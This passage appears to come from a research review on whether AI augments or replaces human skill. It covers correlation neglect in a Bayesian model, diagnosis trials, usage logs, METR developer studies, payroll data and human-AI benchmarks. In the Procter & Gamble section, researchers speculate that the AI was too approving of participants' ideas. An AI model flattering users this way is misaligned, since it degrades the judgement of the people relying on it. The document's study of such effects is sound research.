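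Engines have become far stronger since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, almost every game is now a draw. Even if a person occasionally found a slightly better move than the engine's, it would seldom win the game, so a test comparing the team with the engine alone would find little difference. The human advantage seems to have shrunk gradually, and the tournament results don't show exactly when it ended.

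### A model of when help turns into harm

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for this kind of change. A Bayesian model describes how someone should revise a belief as evidence arrives, giving more weight to more reliable evidence. In this model, a person has some evidence about an unknown quantity, sees an AI's estimate of it, and combines the two.

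The person makes a mistake called correlation neglect, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly come from the same source. Amin and colleagues show how much this matters with an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags her, the chance that she has the disease is about 6.5%. If both flag her on independent evidence, it rises to 83%.

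But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83%.

The effect of AI help is therefore the difference between two things:

gain from AI help = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

The AI does harm when the second term is larger. To calculate both, Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a large pool of small clues. The person has some of the clues and the AI has others, and an estimate based on more clues is more precise. Four numbers describe the situation:

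- p is the strength of what everyone knew beforehand.
- h is the strength of the person's evidence.
- a is the strength of the AI's evidence, which is the model's measure of AI capability.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

Strength here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. With T = p + h + a, the average squared errors are:

person alone = 1 ÷ (p + h)

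AI alone = 1 ÷ (p + a)

team = 1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T²

The first part of the team's error is the error the team would have if the two sets of evidence were independent. The second part is the error added by their overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

Suppose a doctor is estimating how many days patients will stay in hospital. Both p and h are 1, and the doctor already has two-thirds of the AI's clues (λ = 0.67). The table shows the errors as the AI improves, with the lowest of the first three in bold. The last column is for a doctor who knows exactly how the evidence overlaps and allows for it.

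| Strength of the AI (a) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team with correlation neglect | Team that allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.500** | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | **0.488** | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | **0.435** | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The weak AI makes the doctor less accurate because it mostly repeats information she already has, which she then counts twice. The middling AI adds enough new information to outweigh this double counting, so the team does better than either the doctor or the AI alone. With the strong AI, the doctor still does better than she would unaided, but her double counting makes the team's estimate worse than the AI's own. A study that compared only the doctor with and without AI would find the largest benefit with the strong AI, even though the team does worse than that AI alone.

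The AI starts to help when its strength exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 in this example. The AI alone becomes the best choice when its strength exceeds about 1.10, only 10% more than the doctor's. If the overlap is below a half, the first threshold is zero or less, so even a weak AI helps. At an overlap of 0.45, the team remains best until the AI is 1.55 times as strong as the doctor. At 0.85, the team is never best, and the best choice switches from the doctor alone to the AI alone once the AI is stronger.

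Testing the AI alone can't show which of these situations applies. If an AI improves mainly by learning what doctors already know, it will score higher on a benchmark but add little to what doctors can do with its help. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap between what the AI knows and what people know.

### How far the model can be trusted

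Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, leaving the decision to the AI will eventually be best. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the overlap λ stays constant as the AI gets stronger. They assume this because an AI drawing more clues from the same pool should pick up clues the doctor has and clues she lacks in steady proportions. But if the doctor always has 45% of the AI's clues as their number grows, the AI must gradually be acquiring everything she knows.

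Comparing the formulas for the team and the AI alone shows what the conclusion requires. The AI alone is better only when

share of the doctor's evidence that the AI also has > ½ × (1 + h ÷ (p + a))

The right-hand side is always above a half. So if at least half of what the doctor knows is unavailable to the AI, for instance because she learned it by examining the patient, the team remains better however strong the AI becomes. But the team's advantage becomes very small, and an institution might not think it worth the doctor's time.

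The model is not based on data. Nobody has measured λ for a real task, and Amin and colleagues leave this to future work. They cite experiments in which people neglected correlation, including one in which AI predictions made some radiologists' diagnoses worse. But people also make other mistakes, such as ignoring good advice, and they can learn. Raters in the DeepMind study benefited from help as beginners but no longer benefited from the same help once they were practised, so human ability can change as well as the AI's.

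### Diagnosis with language models

Medical diagnosis is a good place to look for the pattern because researchers have tested it repeatedly as language models have improved. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), 20 clinicians listed possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases. Clinicians with search engines and the usual references had the correct diagnosis among their first ten 44.4% of the time, compared with 51.7% for clinicians who also had Google's model and 59.1% for the model alone. Augmentation, the team's gain over clinicians without the model, was therefore about 7 points, and complementarity, its gain over the model alone, was about −7.

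The 2024 trial of GPT-4 with 50 doctors had a similar outcome, though the doctors benefited less. Both studies fit the strong-AI row of the table and the pooled experiments, in which teams underperformed mostly when the AI was better than the human.

Correlation neglect probably doesn't explain the 2024 trial's result, though. In the model, a doctor who counts shared evidence twice still moves a long way towards a strong AI's answer. In the table's last row, she gets more than half of the improvement that the AI alone would bring. The doctors in the trial gained only 2 of the 16 points by which GPT-4 alone was ahead, which looks more like people ignoring good advice. If so, the remedy would be different, because warning doctors about overlapping evidence might make them ignore the AI even more.

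GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. Reviews are not much more current. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified. In the two whose accuracy results could be pooled, clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect from a large harm to a large benefit.

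In two studies that scored how doctors would manage the patient as well as their diagnosis, the average gain was clearer, at 4.9 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians saved no time on average. In studies that tested clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together, the team did not always do better than the AI alone.

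Newer studies have mostly compared AI with doctors instead of combining them. In one published in *Science* in spring 2026, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions while treating a patient.

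Microsoft's study of October 2026, also in *Science*, went further by making the AI and the doctors gather information for themselves. Each simulated case revealed more as they asked questions and ordered tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | 304 very hard cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
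| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | Not reported separately |
| Physicians without references | 22% | Not reported separately |
| Physicians overall | Not reported | 47% |

References alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points on the hard cases. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised an earlier version of the study, which had compared 85.5% for the AI with 20% for physicians. In a fair comparison, people would have the tools they normally use, and the newer figure of 36% for physicians comes closer to that. The physicians were also generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would probably refer such cases to specialists.

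The reported results don't include physicians working with MAI-DxO, so they show that it is much better than these physicians at these cases, but not how much a physician would add to it. The AI got 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. If physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI's, physicians would get 36% of those 17 right, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would add about 6 percentage points. On the emergency cases, it would add about 9. The real gains are probably smaller, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

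### Whether teams are a passing phase

The argument that human-AI teams are transitional is strongest for tasks that stay the same while the AI improves, such as chess. The player and the engine both have the full position, and the rules fix the goal, so the player can't know anything relevant that the engine can't compute. The diagnosis studies suggest that people also have less and less to add on written medical cases. If people are slow to learn how to use each new version, a team that achieves complementarity today may lose it after the next release.

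In medicine, unlike in chess, a person may have evidence that the AI lacks. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out that the OpenAI model in the emergency study worked from text alone, while clinicians also deal with images, sounds and nonverbal cues. In the Bayesian model, such private evidence can keep a person useful. This advantage isn't permanent, because an AI with cameras and other sensors would share more of the evidence.

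The other reading is that people remain useful but do a different part of the work, such as choosing goals, gathering information and checking the results. Carvalho and colleagues, who are clinicians, want AI to make good doctors better and think that asking whether it can replace them is the wrong question. On this view, a team can score below the AI on a fixed set of written cases even though people did essential work beforehand by examining the patients, choosing what to record and deciding which answers count as correct.

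People may be better than AI systems at gathering information only until developers build systems for it, at least when someone can type the information into a computer. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test that gave 21 language models the details of 29 cases in stages. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. A doctor could help with that list, which guides the choice of tests. But MAI-DxO, which chose its own questions and tests, did far better than the physicians.

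Checking the AI's work is an even less secure role for people. In the safety study by Shi and colleagues, people who had AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people who worked without it. As an AI improves, its errors also become rarer, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot, so the person responsible for a decision may not be able to improve it.

More accurate predictions, however, don't settle which goals to pursue. An AI may correctly predict that an operation would give a frail patient another year of life and three months of pain, but whether the operation is worthwhile depends on what the patient wants. Tests with an answer key can't measure how well people choose goals, so their results aren't evidence that people have stopped contributing in this way or that doctors do it well.

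To test the information-gathering claim directly, researchers could randomly assign real patients to be interviewed and examined by a doctor or questioned by the AI, then have the same AI diagnose every patient from the resulting record. If the doctors' records led to more correct diagnoses, the doctors would still be adding something even if they never changed the AI's answer. In Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This again measures the two separately, so it won't quite test the claim.

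## What usage logs, self-reports and workplace records can show

Controlled comparisons of people and AI often take so long that a newer model has replaced the one tested before the results appear. AI companies, employers and payroll firms continually collect data on how people use AI, how much they produce and whom firms hire. These data cover far more people than any experiment, all doing real work, but they seldom include a test of what people can do without AI.

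### How usage logs label a conversation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. Claude itself sorts a sample of conversations into five types, which Anthropic (2026) groups under two labels in its March report:

- Automation covers directive conversations, in which someone hands over a task such as translating a document, and feedback loops, such as having an email edited and then asking for a more casual version.
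- Augmentation covers task iteration, in which the person and Claude refine something over several rounds, validation, in which the person gets feedback, and learning, in which the person asks for explanations.

Here "augmentation" describes how a conversation went. The logs can't show whether the person did better than they would have alone.

These are the shares on Claude.ai, the chat website:

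| | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |

The first three rows come from the January 2026 report. Anthropic (2026) concludes that the underlying trend is still towards automation, though slower than the August figures suggested. The February figure comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of these businesses' use was automation, but the share had fallen sharply by February 2026.

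The shares can change even if nobody changes how they work. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, and programmers moved some of their work to other Anthropic products. The shares also depend on the product. According to the June report by Anthropic (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

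A conversation can count as augmentation even if the person doesn't learn to do the task. Suppose Priya, who can't write database queries, asks Claude for one that adds up last year's sales by region. She notices that the total is too high, and Claude removes the refunds. She then asks for monthly figures, and after four rounds she has a correct report. This is task iteration, which counts as augmentation, and Priya contributed by knowing roughly what the total should be, but she still can't write a query. A professional translator who asks Claude to translate a dull contract is automating, even though she can translate it herself. In the programming-skill experiment, the people who repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code scored lowest on the later quiz, although asking for a check can count as augmentation.

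The logs suggest that people get better at using Claude. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations 73.1% of the time, compared with 66.7% for newer users, and gave fewer directive instructions. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got little out of it may have stopped using it. Getting good results from an AI is also a different skill from doing the work yourself.

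The January report discusses deskilling in the older sense of a job that requires less skill. If travel agents no longer did the tasks that Claude already performs, they would lose complex planning and keep routine work such as buying tickets and collecting payments, whereas property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. These predictions about jobs don't show whether any travel agent has become worse at planning a trip.

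### What people believe about their skills and speed

Anthropic's June report linked a survey of about 9,700 users to records of their conversations. It found that 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more to AI were about as likely as others to say they learned more. Anthropic points out that these self-assessments don't rule out skill erosion.

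An experiment with programmers shows how wrong such beliefs can be. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The blogger Dubach notes that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80.

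The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers used the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI appeared to reduce the time taken by 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

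METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut five of them to 12 minutes and make no difference to the rest, saving her 40% of her time overall. If she holds back the first five because she dreads doing them without AI, the trial will show no saving.

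Even if every developer submitted every task, a larger time saving could come from either better AI or developers getting slower at working by hand, as in Heydari's example of a widening gap.

METR has since returned to self-reports with a more careful survey. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as making an attractive display of their data.

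Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Work records reduce the need to rely on people's memories, but researchers still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used the coding logs of seven staff members to estimate that AI made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. Epoch AI used language models to assess the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. It estimated that on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than an experienced engineer could do unaided in 24 hours, up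 from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat their figures as upper limits on the time saved. Epoch AI explains that engineers without AI would build less, or build something different.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Independent judges can assess the work itself, which avoids relying on what people believe about it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026, *Organization Science*) reports an experiment of this kind. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

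| | Average quality, in standard deviations above individuals without AI | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. When people worked alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more market-oriented ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top 10%, significantly more than individuals without AI. The evidence that AI improved the work of pairs is weaker, because pairs with AI did not produce significantly better proposals on average, or a significantly larger share of top proposals, than pairs without it.

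This is good evidence of augmentation for individuals, but the experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would have done as well by itself. The text of the proposals doesn't settle this either. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their final sentences from the AI, while others took none, but even someone who took nearly all of them may have supplied the idea in the instructions.

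Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment had no withdrawal test, so it also can't show whether commercial staff learned anything about the technical side or only relied on the AI for it that day.

One result hints that using AI weakens people's judgement. Everyone first wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The researchers suggest that the AI may have been too approving, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't worked them out themselves. Either could be true without people having become worse judges in a single day. Asking everyone to rank the same five unfamiliar ideas without AI would be a fairer test of judgement.

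### Output and employment records

Companies also record what their staff produce in their ordinary work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as AI agents spread. The same employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. As agents do more of the work, output per person becomes a weaker measure of the person's own ability. It shows unaided ability only when the AI is unavailable, as it was during the outages in customer support.

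Payroll records cover many more employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

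The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Interviews at 58 companies, reported in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), similarly described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

Researchers disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, summarises two studies. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that firms hired fewer young people in exposed industries after ChatGPT appeared, but that some of the trends may have begun earlier. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, because many of them don't yet have jobs.

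Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and report several weaknesses. The decline is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces this gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to about 8 points, which could be due to chance. But AI may mainly replace what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of its real effect. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

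The study also uses Anthropic's two labels for Claude conversations, automation and augmentation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where a large share of conversations counted as automation, and there was no similar decline where augmentation was common. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, but it depends on labels that describe conversations rather than what workers can do.

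Falling employment can show that firms are replacing labour, but not that AI has replaced human ability. Suppose ten people each write ten reports a week. With AI, each writes 20, and they improve the AI's drafts enough that their abilities complement the AI's. The firm needs only five people if customers still want 100 reports, but 15 if lower prices raise demand to 300, even though each person contributes the same in both cases.

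Payroll records also don't show loss of skill among people who keep their jobs, such as the two Finnish accountants. Graduates who aren't hired do show up in the figures, even though they have lost no skill.

### What each source can establish

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Which tasks people bring to an AI, and how much of each they hand over | Whether they could do the task alone, before or afterwards |
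| Surveys | What people believe about their speed, learning and prospects | Whether those beliefs are right |
| METR's timed trials | How much AI changes the time taken on the tasks developers submit | Its effect on tasks they hold back, or whether using AI has made them slower without it |
| The Procter & Gamble experiment | Whether employees produce better proposals with AI that day | Whether the AI would do as well alone, or what employees can do later without it |
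| Company output records | How much staff and AI produce together | How much of the output depends on the staff's ability |
| Payroll records | How many people firms employ and hire, by age and occupation | Whether AI caused a change, or whether anyone's ability has changed |

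## Benchmarks in which people and AI systems work together

Researchers can use a benchmark to compare AI systems fairly because every system gets the same tasks and scoring rule, whereas usage logs and company records come from whatever work people happen to do. Several research groups have built benchmarks in which a person works with the AI on each task.

### The case for testing models with people

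Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and an AI system solve tasks jointly. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person. Haupt and Brynjolfsson think most benchmarks still reward such imitation, and so encourage AI that replaces people. Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, adds that strong models soon get nearly everything right on exam-style benchmarks, which then can't distinguish between them.

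*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. Machine-learning researchers usually consider a problem solved once an AI working alone beats people at it. The paper claims that this convention steers developers towards replacing people, which would probably lower wages and reduce human influence. The convention also gives AI systems little credit for asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. The paper cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate when working alone could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found the AI's behaviour harder to predict.

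What researchers measure plausibly affects what developers build, since developers advertise their benchmark scores. But Kulveit and colleagues do not measure the size of this effect. They acknowledge that economists usually explain the direction of technological change by prices and policy, and have seldom studied benchmarks. If customers pay more for automation than for assistance, a new leaderboard may have little effect on what developers build.

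A higher team score also doesn't necessarily mean that the AI complements people better, because a developer can raise the score by improving the AI until its users only need to copy its answers.

Both groups want to keep tests of the AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues would screen every model with these tests, try out designs with simulated users, and test systems close to release with real participants.

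### Ranking models on a fixed budget

A centaur evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. It also limits the resources, since a team with unlimited time or computing could win without having a better AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes the score as:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is the performance of a team using model i, K is the computing budget in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and L is human time in minutes. Y is the performance of the AI alone when L is zero, and of the human alone when K is zero.

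Suppose researchers test three models with the same token budget. People without AI score 50 after 10 minutes and 62 after 30.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Team with 10 minutes of human time | 74 | 75 | 50 |
| Team with 30 minutes of human time | 78 | 84 | 62 |
| Gain from 30 minutes of human time | 8 | 24 | 42 |

Model A scores higher than model B on an ordinary benchmark, but B is the better choice for someone who can spend half an hour on each task. For someone with 10 minutes per task, the two are almost equally good. A single ranking would hide this, so benchmarks have to report the time budget alongside the score.

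The Lab also recommends reporting marginal value, the amount the score rises with each extra minute or token. Between 10 and 30 minutes, an extra minute adds 0.2 points with model A and 0.45 with model B. But marginal value would be a bad way to rank models. Model C has the highest marginal value, 0.6 points a minute, only because it is useless and the person does all the work.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest running such tests with paid online workers, inside companies that already compare versions of their products, or as competitions between human-AI teams. They are still preparing their own evaluations, so the evidence comes from other groups' benchmarks.

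### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people on 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, earning 10 cents for each correct answer. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Half of the participants had to try each of the nine questions themselves before they could use the chatbot.

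When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama on average. Its lead fell to 9 points when people used the chatbot right away, and to 5 points when they had to answer before using it. A buyer who saw only the 25-point gap could overestimate how much the larger model would help.

The conversations suggest why the lead shrank. Only 34% followed the pattern the benchmark assumes, in which the person types in the question almost word for word, the AI answers it and the person submits that answer. People often asked a related question instead, or left out a number that the problem needed. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer on questions GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations.

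People also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, people did worse than the AI alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. This fits the pooled experiments, in which complementarity was rarer when the AI was stronger than the person.

The scores of the person and the AI working alone did not fully predict the team's results either. Predictions from a formula based on both scores for each question had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the team's accuracy. Some of the shortfall comes from chance, because few people answered each question.

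### Programmers with better and worse models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better coding models make programmers more productive. The 243 participants, most of them computer-science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while the others had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

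Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, and those with Meta's weakest model, CodeLlama-7b, took 10 seconds more. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

Large gains on a standard coding benchmark sometimes made little difference to people. In the chat version of Mozannar and colleagues' study, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on the benchmark than CodeLlama-7b, and people using it were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o brought no significant further improvement, although the researchers added its group later and without random assignment. With only 25 to 35 people per group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences between models.

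People's preferences were a poor guide to performance. As they typed, they accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions and 9% of the smaller CodeLlama-7b's, even though the larger model saved them time. This matters because companies can count accepted suggestions far more easily than they can run an experiment.

### Separating ability alone from ability with AI

A team's score depends on the people as well as the model. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate the two contributions separately using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, so a person who happens to get hard questions isn't marked down for it. In a simplified version, the chance of a correct answer is:

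alone: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

with AI: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − κ − a))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, θ is the person's ability when working alone, κ is their ability to work with AI, and a is the model's contribution. Suppose a and b are both 1. Dana has a θ of 1 and a κ of 0.5, while Eli has a θ of 0 and a κ of 1. Dana has a 50% chance of answering correctly alone and a 62% chance with AI. Eli has a 27% chance alone and a 73% chance with AI.

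Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to data on 667 people solving reasoning problems. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23. They call this synergy, but they compare people using AI with people alone, so the result shows augmentation and does not establish complementarity. ChatBench uses the same two models, so the shrinking gap between them may not be independent evidence.

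People's ability to work with AI differs from their ability to work alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that a statistical model that gave each person two separate abilities predicted their answers better than a model with one, by about five times the standard error of the difference. People who did well with AI on questions the AI could solve also tended to do well with it on questions it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), so they were probably doing more than passing on its answers.

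Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, performed better when working with AI but not when working alone. These people may give the AI the information it needs, which many ChatBench participants failed to do. This finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people to take another's perspective would improve their results with AI.

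### Tasks chosen to need both partners

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is a programming benchmark that first appeared in December 2025. Its tasks are meant to be hard for either a person or an AI to do well alone. They include vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code, which are meant to be hard for the AI, and a lot of routine programming, which slows people down. In the study, 45 computer-science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding assistants each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub's Copilot, with an hour for each task.

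| | Tasks solved | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 18.9% | 0 |
| AI alone (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.7% | 0.5 million |
| Team | 31.1% | 2.2 million |

People solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with Copilot, a statistically significant difference. Complementarity is 12 percentage points.

The AI scored near zero because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of the examples and several leading models at most 10% each. The benchmark therefore shows that people can add a lot on tasks where AI fails, but not how common such tasks are in programming.

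The team also used more than four times as many tokens as the AI, so the comparison doesn't hold computation constant. The difference probably matters little, because allowing the AI ten attempts at each task, which would use about 5 million tokens, raised its success rate only to 3.1%.

Luo and colleagues point out that whether a task needs a human depends on which AI is used. They tested the models available in Copilot in July 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Repeating the AI-alone test with current models would show how many of the tasks still need a person.

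### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, reports the largest gap between how an AI performs alone and how people perform when using it. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to respond to as if they were at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

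| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, average of three models | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using their normal methods chose the right action about as often as people using an AI, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Some of the loss happened during the conversations, where the models named a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, compared with about 95% when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the person's first message left out important information. People then failed to use much of what the models told them, since fewer than 35% of their final answers included a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct,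 and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the gap to test cases that someone has already put into clear medical terms, which doctors normally do by questioning the patient. In an older study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. An AI that asked better questions might therefore recover much of the first loss, but people would still have to recognise the right suggestion.

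The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The models are also old. But the study is strong evidence that medical exam scores can't replace a test with users. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%.

### Human uplift studies

The Oxford experiment is a human uplift study, which measures how much access to an AI changes people's performance compared with a control group. AI companies and governments also use such studies to judge whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run these studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems specific to companies'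 internal studies.

Suitable participants can be hard to recruit. Researchers studying lawyers may have to settle for law students because lawyers' time costs too much, and researchers studying terrorism can't recruit terrorists. Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand, give everyone some training or balance the groups by experience. Riedl and Weidmann's method could also help by estimating each participant's ability to work with AI and adjusting the model's score for it.

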